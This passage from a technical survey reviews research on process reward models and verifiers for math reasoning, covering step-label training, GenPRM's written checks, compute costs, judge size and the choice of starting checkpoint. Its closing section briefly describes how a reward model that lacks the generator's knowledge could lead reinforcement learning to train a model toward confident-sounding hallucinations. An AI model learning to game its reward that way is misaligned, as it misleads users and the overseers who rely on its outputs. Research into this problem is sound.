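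The gain also depended on hard labels. With soft labels, the same filtering raised F1 only from 40.2 to 49.3. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label penalizes a correct step whenever some of its continuations fail, so the model learns to score correct steps too low.

The finished 7B classifier scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, while its teacher, the 72B judge, scores 61.2. Imitation can't explain this, because the PRM trained on the judge's labels for the 860,000 solutions, without filtering, scored only 46.5. One likely reason is that the classifier learned from Monte Carlo labels, which use the known final answers, and the judge isn't given those answers on ProcessBench.

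### Step classifiers with four billion parameters

In 2026, two groups trained good step classifiers from Qwen3-4B without step labels. Each group used just one label per solution to work out which steps were to blame.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the idea that one wrong step makes a solution wrong. Their classifier estimates, after each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. Training then needs a rule for combining these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. The obvious rule is to take the highest, but when the researchers tried this, the model learned to raise the alarm only at the last step. It had become an ORM. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favors suspicious steps:

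$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily the average weights steps with high error probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and error probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are about 0.01, 0.62 and 0.37, and the prediction is 0.85, compared with 0.6 for a plain average. If the model flagged only the last step of a flawed solution, the prediction would fall short of 1, so training pushes the model to flag earlier steps too.

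Jia and colleagues trained this classifier on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, after reducing the human annotations to one label per solution for whether it contained an error. The classifier's F1 on ProcessBench was 64.3, close to that of a version trained on the full step labels. This score may be slightly inflated, since the $\alpha$ of 0.2 was the value that worked best on ProcessBench itself. The method also tolerates some bad labels. When they replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled correct, F1 fell only to 62.0.

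The labels in that experiment came from people who had read the solutions. The same method reached just 40.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when it used the Math-Shepherd solutions with final answers as the only labels. The larger backbone is also from an older generation of Qwen, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

Final answers can provide more information than that, however. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) also used the Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels. They first trained a small model to take numerical representations of a solution's steps and predict whether the solution would succeed, then calculated how much each step contributed to the prediction. To make these estimates more stable, they looked up similar steps in other solutions. If a kind of step appears in solutions that succeed 70% of the time, and the average success rate is 55%, that raises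 the estimate of its contribution.

A Qwen3-4B classifier trained on both signals scored 60.0, while the same backbone scored 35.5 when every step received the label of the final answer. Neither model had outside information about individual steps, so the 24.5-point gain comes from a better way of assigning the same evidence to steps. Looking up similar steps accounts for 4.6 points of the gain, and replacing the similar steps with random ones removed the lookup's benefit.

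Bao and colleagues found a smaller advantage in code generation, where the label is whether a program passes all its tests. With four candidate programs, their 4B verifier picked a working one 43.7% of the time, against 43.5% for the version with copied labels. With 32 candidates, the rates were 52.1% and 48.6%. As with larger backbones, better labels help very little when there are few candidates.

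These classifiers score 60.0 and 64.3, one below and one above GPT-4o, which scores 61.9 as a prompted judge. Both are well below the 7B Qwen PRM from early 2025, which scores 73.5 and whose training used a 72B judge.

### Writing and running a check

A small verifier can also do more computation on each solution. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained generative PRMs with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each step, the model writes an analysis in ordinary language and then a short Python program to test the step. It reads the program's output and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. The step's score is the probability of "yes".

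In the class-average example, such a program could compute both 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 and the expression that replaced it in step 2. It would print 2,520 and 2,500, and the model would only have to compare them. A discriminative PRM has to detect the discrepancy in a single pass, without generating any intermediate calculations.

GenPRM can repeat its whole check of a step with random variation and average the scores. If three checks give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the step counts as wrong. The next table shows F1 on ProcessBench with one check per step and with eight.

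| GenPRM size | One verdict | Eight verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

With eight verdicts, the 1.5B model passes GPT-4o (61.9) and the 7B model passes the 72B Qwen PRM (78.3). With one verdict, neither does.

Most of the improvement over ordinary classification comes from the written analysis. A 7B model trained on the same labels to answer yes or no immediately scored 60.0, 15.2 points below GenPRM with a single verdict. The programs add less. With eight verdicts, the full version scored 80.5, a model trained to write only analyses scored 78.8, and one trained to write only programs scored 69.6.

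GenPRM also uses an unusual labeling rule. Zhao and colleagues compare the success rate of continuations before and after a step, and label the step wrong if the rate falls below 80% of its earlier value. A drop from 80% to 40%, for example, gives a ratio of 0.5, so they label the step wrong. The more common rule would label it right because some continuations still succeed. For the 7B model with one verdict, GenPRM's rule raised F1 from 73.2 to 75.2.

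So extra computation doesn't fully explain GenPRM's win over the 72B Qwen PRM. The two were trained on different labels, and GenPRM starts from reasoning-trained checkpoints, while the Qwen PRM starts from an instruction-tuned math model. GenPRM also had its own large teacher, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which wrote the example checks it learned from. The researchers discarded about half of this data because QwQ-32B's verdicts disagreed with the Monte Carlo labels, leaving 23,000 training examples. When prompted as a judge, QwQ-32B scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, higher than any version of GenPRM.

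Pooling verdicts helps only when the model is usually right. A majority of five independent checks of a step is right 68% of the time if each check has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. This may be why pooling eight verdicts lowered the 1.5B model's score on GSM8K from 52.8 to 51.3, while raising it by 8 to 10 points on the three harder sets.

Extra verdicts also don't make up for a lack of parameters in small verifiers. The 1.5B model with eight verdicts is 11.8 points behind the 7B model with one, but the 7B model with eight is 2.9 points ahead of the 32B model with one. As with discriminative PRMs, the benefit of added parameters shrinks as models get larger. This suggests choosing a verifier with several billion parameters before adding repeated checks.

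### What the written checks cost

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a verifier with $S$ parameters reads $L$ tokens and writes $k$ sets of checks with $C$ tokens each, the total is roughly

$$2S\,(L + kC)$$

For a classifier, $k$ is zero. Suppose a problem and its solution take 500 tokens, the solution has eight steps, and GenPRM writes 300 tokens about each step. One set of checks then takes 2,400 tokens. These lengths are assumed, but the F1 scores are published.

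| Verifier | Tokens | Operations (trillions) | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B classifier | 500 | 7 | 73.5 |
| 7B, one written verdict per step | 2,900 | 41 | 75.2 |
| 1.5B, eight written verdicts | 19,700 | 59 | 63.4 |
| 72B classifier | 500 | 72 | 78.3 |
| 7B, eight written verdicts | 19,700 | 276 | 80.5 |

On these assumptions, the small model that beats the 72B classifier uses almost four times as much computation. To match the classifier's computation, it could use only about 73 tokens to check each step, which leaves little room for an analysis and a program. The 1.5B model with eight verdicts is a poor choice, since one verdict from the 7B model takes less computation and scores far higher. The 7B classifier seems to have the best score for its computation in the table.

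Memory matters as well as the number of operations. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 72B model fill 144 gigabytes and need several ordinary data-center GPUs, while those of a 7B model fill 14 gigabytes and fit on one. For someone with a single GPU, the compute-heavy way of using a 7B model may be the only way to score above 78. The classifier is faster, however, because it reads all 500 tokens in one pass, while GenPRM has to write its checks one token after another, even if the eight sets run in parallel.

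The same computation could generate more solutions instead. A 7B generator uses 7 trillion operations to write a 500-token solution, so it could write about 39 more with the computation needed for eight written verdicts on one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *GenPRM*, tested this tradeoff on AMC23, a set of competition problems. With a small token budget, majority voting over more solutions was more accurate than using written checks. With a large budget, written checks were more accurate, presumably because majority voting gains little after the first few dozen solutions.

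The same arithmetic gives the point at which distillation starts to save compute. A 72B judge that reads a 500-token solution and writes 1,000 tokens about it uses 216 trillion operations, about 31 times as many as a 7B classifier. Labeling 860,000 solutions with the judge therefore takes about as much compute as the classifier saves over its first 890,000 solutions, or only about 14,000 problems with 64 candidates each. The Monte Carlo continuations and the training itself would add to the compute needed, but anyone who uses a verifier at scale should make up for it quickly.

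### Giving the verifier a reference solution

Checking a solution against a correct one is easier than checking it from scratch, and it seems to need a smaller model. *DRT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this while using reinforcement learning to train an 8B model that reads images and text. Before training, GPT-5.1 wrote reference solutions, checked them, and discarded those with unsupported steps. During training, a judge compared each attempt with the reference and counted how many reference steps the attempt reproduced, how many of those rested on invented facts, and how many steps were useful.

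The researchers repeated the training with five sizes of Qwen3 as the judge. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, not the judge's own accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy of trained model (%) | Average output (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 63.5 | 449 |
| 14B | 66.2 | 378 |
| 30B (about 3B active) | 66.7 | 284 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 244 |
| 235B (about 22B active) | 67.2 | 207 |

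Every judge from 14B up came within a point of the 235B one. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge gave 67.5, so a better judge would apparently have added little. The 30B and 235B judges are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 30B judge uses the fewest operations per token of the five, though it still needs enough memory for all 30 billion parameters.

The 8B judge did noticeably worse. Its rewards still improved the model, which had scored 61.7 before reinforcement learning. But the model did slightly better, reaching 64.5, when Xu and colleagues rewarded only the format and the final answer and gave no credit for steps. This is one of the few results that put a rough lower limit on useful judge size, although the judge was prompted and had a complicated counting task. An 8B model trained specifically for the job might do better.

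Larger judges also led to much shorter answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that matching steps to a reference is fairly easy, while deciding whether an additional step is useful takes finer judgment. That would explain why accuracy levels off at 14B while answers keep getting shorter.

A reference solution can substitute for verifier size in reinforcement learning on problems that someone has already solved. Most uses of best-of-N require the verifier to choose between answers to a new problem, so it has no reference solution to rely on.

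### Below one billion parameters

Very few researchers have tested verifiers this small. The 0.5B PRM performed worst in the seven-size Qwen2.5 sweep, and the prompted 0.6B verifier in the *AgentV-RL* experiments got worse when it had more candidates to choose from.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The models had no verifier training and were prompted to judge whole responses. Each item has four responses, one of which is best, so random guessing would score 25%. When the models rated answers to mathematics problems one at a time, Qwen3-0.6B scored 21.1% and Gemma3-270M scored 18.7%. A score below chance probably means the model often gave several responses the same rating, or no usable rating.

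Some much larger models did just as badly, so size isn't the whole explanation. Llama3-8B scored 21.4%, Mistral-7B scored 10.1%, and the best models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both scored only 35.7%. The experiment shows that prompting is a poor way to get a verifier out of a small model, but not what a 0.6B model could do after training on good step labels.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues propose having small models guess the instruction behind a response instead of rating the response. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. On items that test whether a response stays on topic, this raised Qwen3-0.6B from 18.8% to 65.7%. On mathematics, it raised the same model only to 26.3%, barely better than chance, and Gemma3-270M to 22.4%. An obvious weakness in mathematics is that a wrong solution can still make clear what the problem was about.

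Distillation is the more promising route. In the Weaver project, researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined scores of many larger verifiers. That model scores whole solutions, so it is an ORM. It is evidence that a very small network can learn to make judgments it couldn't have made when prompted, but it doesn't show that such a network can find the step where a solution goes wrong.

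### Where small verifiers still fail

The 4B classifier from Bao and colleagues rejects too many correct solutions to hard problems. It accepts 94.8% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only about 60% on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. If a generator produces two correct solutions to such a problem and the verifier judges them independently, it will reject both about 16% of the time. Best-of-N can still select a correct solution if it outscores the wrong ones, but a system that discards every rejected solution would lose both.

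The 7B Qwen PRM has the opposite weakness. On Omni-MATH, it accepts 83.0% of the correct solutions, slightly more than the 72B version, but fails to locate the error in 45% of the flawed ones, compared with 35% for the 72B version. An average F1 doesn't show this difference, which matters if the verifier is meant to catch mistakes.

Small models can also fail on easy material. With eight verdicts, the 1.5B GenPRM scores 51.3 on GSM8K, lower than on any of the competition sets and far below the 81.0 of the 7B version. Skywork's 1.5B classifier, which is much weaker overall, scores higher, at 59.0. GenPRM's training problems all came from MATH, so the smallest model may have generalized badly to a different style of problem, though the 7B model did not have this difficulty with the same training data.

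Results are worse outside mathematics. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 67,000 solutions from 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology, and tested it on held-out solutions from the same collection. Even with full step labels, it accepted only 36.4% of the correct solutions and had an F1 of 49.5. With one label per solution, the figures were 33.1% and 46.0. Both versions located the first error in about three quarters of the flawed solutions, so they seem to flag errors too readily. It isn't clear that size is the cause. A 4B model may lack the knowledge of law or psychology needed to recognize a correct argument, but the step labels could also be unreliable, and the researchers didn't train a larger model for comparison.

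A good ProcessBench score is also weak evidence of how well a small verifier chooses among many candidates. The 1B Llama PRM stopped improving when it had many to choose from. Better labels may help with this problem too. In best-of-N tests with up to 64 candidates, the 4B classifier from Bao and colleagues kept improving and reached 90.0% on MATH-500. The same backbone trained on copied final-answer labels did worse with 64 candidates than with two, on MATH-500 and on a set of college problems.

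## Should a verifier start from a base, instruction-tuned, math-specialized or reasoning model?

Most strong mathematical PRMs start from a model with extra training in mathematics, but there is little direct evidence that this is the best choice. A proper test would train PRMs from several checkpoints of the same size on the same step labels, and hardly anyone has done this. Researchers have come closer with outcome reward models, where the model family affected performance on mathematics more than the kind of post-training (training on instructions and preferences after pretraining) did.

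The best-known PRMs started from different kinds of checkpoint. Lightman and colleagues started from the base GPT-4 and from small models pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and trained both on extra mathematical text. They report that this text improved mathematical reasoning, but that is evidence about solving problems rather than checking solutions. For MATH problems, the *Math-Shepherd* verifier started from Llemma-34B, which had additional pretraining on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues started their 7B and 72B PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and varied the labels in their experiments, but not the checkpoint. These starting points seem to have been sensible defaults rather than choices based on comparing checkpoints.

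### Base against instruction-tuned

Three groups have trained PRMs on the same labels, starting from either the base or the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used the base version in *DuaShepherd*. Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, as did Jia and colleagues, whose PRM was a baseline for their own method. The table gives the PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

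| Starting checkpoint | Trained by | Math-Shepherd labels | PRM800K labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Wu and colleagues | 25.3 | 57.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | Zhang and colleagues | 28.9 | 56.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | Jia and colleagues | 27.8 | Not tested |

The base version scores 1.0 point higher than the instruction-tuned version with the human labels and 2.5 to 3.6 points lower with the Monte Carlo labels. The two runs from the instruction-tuned version differ by 1.1 points, so training details can produce gaps about that large. The groups may also have used different thresholds to turn scores into predictions. Wu and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5, while the standard ProcessBench procedure chooses it using the GSM8K problems. The choice between base and instruction-tuned seems to matter little here, especially since changing the labels moves F1 by about 30 points.

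A base checkpoint can also make a fairly good PRM. Wu and colleagues gave the same base model two scoring heads. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct, and the other whether they will lead to the right answer. Multiplying the two scores gave an F1 of 65.5, with no human labels beyond those in PRM800K.

### Does a better solver make a better verifier?

*AceMath* (2024) contains one of the few experiments that change only the starting checkpoint, although its verifiers are ORMs. The developers used the same data to train ORMs starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models and from their own AceMath-Instruct models. Both sets of models were built on the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, but AceMath-Instruct had different instruction training and is better at solving problems. In the tests, each ORM chose among eight solutions drawn from the output of eight language models. Both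 columns below are averages over the same seven benchmarks.

| Starting checkpoint | Solving accuracy in one attempt (%) | ORM's best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| AceMath-7B-Instruct | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| AceMath-72B-Instruct | 71.8 | 69.5 |

AceMath leads by almost four points at solving problems, but the ORMs trained from it lead by only half a point. The ORMs' small advantage appears at both model sizes, which is some evidence that it is real. The developers averaged over 100 random draws of candidates, so random variation in sampling is unlikely to explain it, but random variation in training could. AceMath models also generated some of the solutions in the training data, which may have favored the AceMath checkpoints.

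The same developers compared general and math-specialized base models as starting points for solvers. At 72 billion parameters, the math-specialized start led by only 0.7 points (71.8 against 71.1). At 1.5 billion, its lead was much larger. The experiment didn't include verifiers, but if the same is true of them, math specialization would be most useful for small PRMs.

### Forty starting points for outcome reward models

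Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained ORMs from 40 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, a small collection of responses with human ratings and preferences. They tuned the learning rate for each model separately because a shared setting would have favored some models.

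Each model was trained in two ways. One taught it to score the better of two responses higher, and the other taught it to predict ratings for qualities such as coherence and correctness. The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Llama 3 models were the usual choice at the time and accounted for half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues sorted the 40 models into three size groups and compared each with the Llama model in its group. The best alternatives scored 3% to 14% higher in relative terms. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently outperformed Llama models of similar size.

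Training 40 reward models is expensive, so the researchers also tested whether the starting models' scores on 33 common benchmarks could predict which would work best. Scores on several benchmarks had a correlation above 0.8 with reward-model performance. The strongest predictor was ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. But even benchmarks that correlated well across all 40 models didn't reliably identify the best few. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better. Its shortlists of five to ten models overlapped with the true best by 18% more, on average, than those from the best single benchmark. Published scores can therefore narrow the choice, but a developer would still have to train verifiers from several candidates.

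This evidence concerns judging whole responses to many kinds of request. Even in the reasoning category, only 31% of the pairs are about mathematics, and the rest are about code. Starting points could rank differently for PRMs.

### Which stages of post-training help?

The Tulu 3 developers post-trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in three stages and released a checkpoint after each, so researchers can follow one model through its post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The third is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check.

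Ahrabian and colleagues trained ORMs from all three checkpoints, as well as from the Llama base model and Meta's own instruction-tuned version. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did the same with different data and a harder test. The reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian, overall | Ahrabian, reasoning | Malik, overall | Malik, math |
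| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 72.9 | 79.1 | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Tulu 3 after RL | 80.2 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 |

In both studies, every post-trained checkpoint beats the base model overall. The results differ on mathematics and reasoning, where the SFT checkpoint has the highest reasoning score in the first study and the lowest math score in the second. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that the stages after SFT do harm, perhaps because they focus on human preferences at the expense of other abilities, but the second study doesn't support this conclusion.

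The math results are noisy because there are only 183 questions. The best and worst checkpoints differ by nine questions, or 4.9 points, and each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The ranking of the checkpoints also depends on the training data. Malik and colleagues used two collections of preferences, separately and together. The DPO checkpoint beat the SFT one by 1.1 points with the first collection, lost by 2.8 with the second, and won by 4.9 with both. The checkpoint's training stage seems to have no stable effect on math, at least none large enough for this test to detect.

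The overall scores are therefore a poor guide for building a mathematical PRM. In the second study, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of the base model raised the overall score by 7.9 points but the math score by only 0.5, or one question. Most of the improvement came in other categories, such as safety and recognizing equally good answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning added 5.1 points overall and 3.3 on math.

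### Why a poor critic can become a good classifier

How well a checkpoint finds errors when prompted is a misleading guide to whether it suits PRM training. The next table shows ProcessBench F1 for Qwen2.5 models that were prompted to find the first wrong step but not trained as verifiers. Jia and colleagues report the 7B figures, and Wu and colleagues report the 72B figures.

| Problems | General 7B | Math 7B | Coding 7B | General 72B | Math 72B |
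| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 36.5 | 26.8 | 14.3 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| MATH | 36.6 | 25.7 | 6.5 | 61.8 | 52.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.7 | 14.2 | 4.1 | 54.6 | 32.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 27.4 | 12.7 | 1.8 | 52.2 | 31.7 |
| Average | 32.6 | 19.9 | 6.7 | 61.2 | 45.5 |

The math models solve problems much better than the general ones but are worse critics at both sizes. The coding model is worse still. Specialization of any kind, not just in mathematics, may make a model less able to carry out an unfamiliar request. A math-specialized model has mostly practiced writing solutions, but in this test it has to answer with a paragraph number.

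The math model probably reports "no error" for nearly every solution, though its scores don't prove this. On Omni-MATH, its F1 of 12.7 means that its accuracy on either correct or flawed solutions is between about 7% and 13%. If it passes nearly all the correct solutions, it finds the error in only about one flawed solution in fifteen. But F1 would be equally low if it rejected nearly all the correct solutions, or often gave its verdict in an unusable form.

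Different training can produce a much better PRM from the same checkpoint. Jia and colleagues trained PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with six methods that used no human step labels, and the average F1 ranged from 27.8 to 40.2. Training the same checkpoint on Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels gave an average F1 of 73.5.

To see how this is possible, recall that a PRM replaces the model's output layer with a scoring head. If $h$ is the internal state at the end of a step, a simple head computes

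$$r = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose one of the numbers in $h$ tends to be 2 after a correct step and −2 after a wrong one. A head that multiplies this number by 1.5 and ignores the rest gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The original output layer might make no use of that number when the model answers a question about errors, because its training never required it to. A model can thus carry information about correctness that doesn't affect its written answers.

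This explanation is plausible, but the results above don't establish it. PRM training usually changes the whole backbone as well as the head, so it could be creating the ability to detect errors instead of exposing one the backbone already had. Freezing the backbone and training only the head would distinguish between the two possibilities.

Training also doesn't always help. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd labels beat the prompted model on GSM8K (62.5 against 26.8) but scored lower on Omni-MATH (7.7 against 12.7), where it marked nearly everything as correct. Jia and colleagues got almost the same Omni-MATH score, 8.1, from their own run with these labels.

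None of these studies trained PRMs from both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the same step labels. The math model is a good starting point, but we don't know whether it is better than the general one.

### Reasoning-trained checkpoints

Reasoning models are strong critics when they can write out their checks. As prompted judges on ProcessBench, two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 87.9 and 71.5 respectively, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is more than twice QwQ's size, scored 61.2. These results don't show that reasoning models make good step classifiers, because a discriminative PRM has to score a step without writing any tokens, and a reasoning model may detect a mistake only after recalculating the step over several hundred.

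*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) trains two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score the long drafts that reasoning models write before their answers. The training data contains about 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, each with a draft and an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Because the reasoning comes from this data rather than the starting checkpoint, the paper doesn't test whether starting from a reasoning model helps.

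GenPRM starts from reasoning-trained checkpoints, but it writes out its checks, so it can use that training directly. We therefore can't infer from its results how well such a checkpoint would work as a one-pass classifier.

Some existing classifiers may have started from reasoning-trained models without being described that way. The standard Qwen3 models can write long reasoning before they answer, and several of the PRMs described earlier used Qwen3 backbones. The Qwen3-4B classifier that Jia and colleagues trained on PRM800K solutions scored 64.3, while the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkpoints scored 56.5 and 57.5 with labels from the same collection. Reasoning training could account for some of this lead, but so could other improvements between the two Qwen generations or the way Jia and colleagues selected their 30,000 solutions.

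Tulu 3's last training stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which is also how developers usually train reasoning models, so comparing the checkpoints before and after it gives a rough controlled test. Starting the ORM from the RL checkpoint instead of the DPO one lowered its reasoning score by 1.6 points in one study and its math score by 1.1 points in the other. Neither drop is large, and Tulu 3 doesn't write the long chains of reasoning that distinguish a model like o1-mini. Still, these results give no sign that this kind of training makes a better starting point for a classifier.

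The Olmo 3 checkpoints described earlier would allow a proper comparison, and at 7 billion parameters they are small enough for many groups to train.

### Pretraining a model to judge

All the checkpoints discussed so far come from training a model to write text. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that adds a pretraining stage meant only for judging. In this stage, the model learns to recognize when two texts come from the same language model.

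They assembled a pool of 184 models, including 78 intermediate checkpoints of a single model. For each training example, they took the opening of a document and picked two models at random. The first wrote two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the second wrote one, $B_1$. The reward model $r$ gives a score to a pair of continuations, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B_1)\big)$$

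The loss is 0.13 if the pair from the same model scores 2 higher than the mixed pair, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. This stage needs no human labels, so the amount of data is limited only by the budget for generating it.

A short second stage trains the reward model on human preferences. Annotators rank three answers to a prompt. The best answer serves as a reference, and the model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to it than the worst is. After training, the model still needs a reference to compare each answer with.

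Dou and colleagues started from InternLM2.5 models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and repeated the fine-tuning without the new pretraining stage. They then used each reward model to train the same 8B chat model by reinforcement learning. The table gives the chat model's average score on 20 benchmarks, which was 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| How the reward model was made | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
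| --- | --- | --- |
| POLAR pretraining, then fine-tuning | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning only, without reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The pretraining stage added 3.2 points to the small reward model and 2.4 to the large one. The small model with this stage beat the large model without it, so a better starting checkpoint made up for having about a quarter of the parameters. The gains on the mathematics benchmarks alone were smaller, at 1.0 and 1.4 points.

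The pretraining took about 18,000 GPU-hours for the 1.8B model (320 GPUs for 57 hours) and about 160,000 for the 7B model (912 GPUs for 175 hours). That much compute makes sense for a checkpoint that many people will reuse, but not for a single verifier.

It is unclear whether a pretraining stage like POLAR's would help a PRM. POLAR compares whole answers, and two texts from the same model need not be equally correct. A weak model may also make the same mistake in two solutions, and the pretraining task would reward the judge for recognizing that they are similar. A version for PRMs might need a task that depends on whether each step is valid.

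### Model family and familiar test problems

Comparing checkpoints from different families mixes the effect of training stage with every other difference between them. In the second Tulu study, the ORM trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 68.3 on math, while the one trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 61.2. That 7.1-point gap is larger than the gap between any two of the Llama and Tulu checkpoints. The ORM trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.6, slightly higher than one trained from a 70B Llama model, which scored 69.9. Neither Qwen model is specialized for math.

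The label "math-specialized" is hard to compare across families because a general Qwen model may have learned from more mathematics than another developer's specialized model. *AceMath* reports that training on mathematical and coding examples helped Llama more than Qwen2.5, and suggests that Qwen2.5's pretraining may already have included many such examples.

Jia and colleagues trained PRMs from both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The Qwen version scored higher with all six training methods, by 1.6 to 7.9 points. The two backbones differ in family, size and specialization, so we can't tell from this result which of these matters. The training method made more difference than the backbone, with F1 ranging from 21.8 to 37.6 across methods for Llama alone.

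Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, but outsiders can estimate parts of it. Ahrabian and colleagues took a million documents from sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia and measured how well each model predicted them. The score for a document is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

A higher score suggests that the document was in the model's training data, although ordinary wording can also make a document easy to predict. The profiles of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 were very similar, which suggests that the three generations share much of their training data. Adding these scores to the formula for predicting reward-model performance cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. Some of the checkpoint's apparent effect may therefore come from its model family's training data.

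Pretraining may also have included the test problems, which researchers call contamination. In the class-average example, a verifier that had memorized the answer 84 could reject a solution ending in 83.33 without checking the steps. This would help in a best-of-N test. The benefit would probably be smaller on ProcessBench, where the verifier must also locate the error in step 2. Math-specialized checkpoints were trained on the most mathematical text, so they are the most likely to be contaminated. Contamination could therefore make specialization look more useful than it is.

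PRM training can introduce the same problem. PRM800K includes solutions to 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, which is why Lightman and colleagues tested only on the other 500. ProcessBench also uses MATH problems, so PRM800K may contain labeled solutions to some of them.

The simplest safeguard against a model having already seen the test problems is to use new ones. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on exams released after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data. The PRM's lead over majority voting was largest on the AMC competition problems, where it scored 53.2% against 32.8%. Its ability to choose good solutions therefore didn't depend on having seen the problems, but they didn't compare it with a PRM trained from another checkpoint.

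Malik and colleagues compared checkpoints on math questions from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked the questions for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. The Qwen models' lead over the Llama models is therefore unlikely to come from memorized answers, though Qwen may have been trained on more questions of this kind.

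## Should a verifier start from the model it will judge?

A copy of the generator is a sensible starting point for a verifier that provides rewards during reinforcement learning. For a verifier that only chooses among finished solutions, there is little evidence that a copy does better, and a model from another family may catch more of the generator's mistakes. Both conclusions are tentative because nobody seems to have tested them directly by training two PRMs on the same step labels, one starting from the generator and the other from an equally capable model of another family.

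A copy here means a second set of weights that verifier training changes separately from the original. Using a single network to both generate and judge solutions is a different design.

### The case for a copy

Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its second generation of open models, from checkpoints of the chat model. These reward models score whole chat responses. The *Llama 2* report (2023) argues that a reward model trained this way "knows" what the chat model knows, whereas a mismatch could lead it to favor hallucinations.

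Suppose a user asks where a minor composer was born. If the chat model has learned the right town but the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't distinguish a true answer from an invented one and may give the higher score to whichever sounds more confident. Reinforcement learning would then train the chat model to sound confident. The same could happen in mathematics if the generator uses a theorem that the verifier never learned, because the verifier couldn't reliably judge whether the step is valid.

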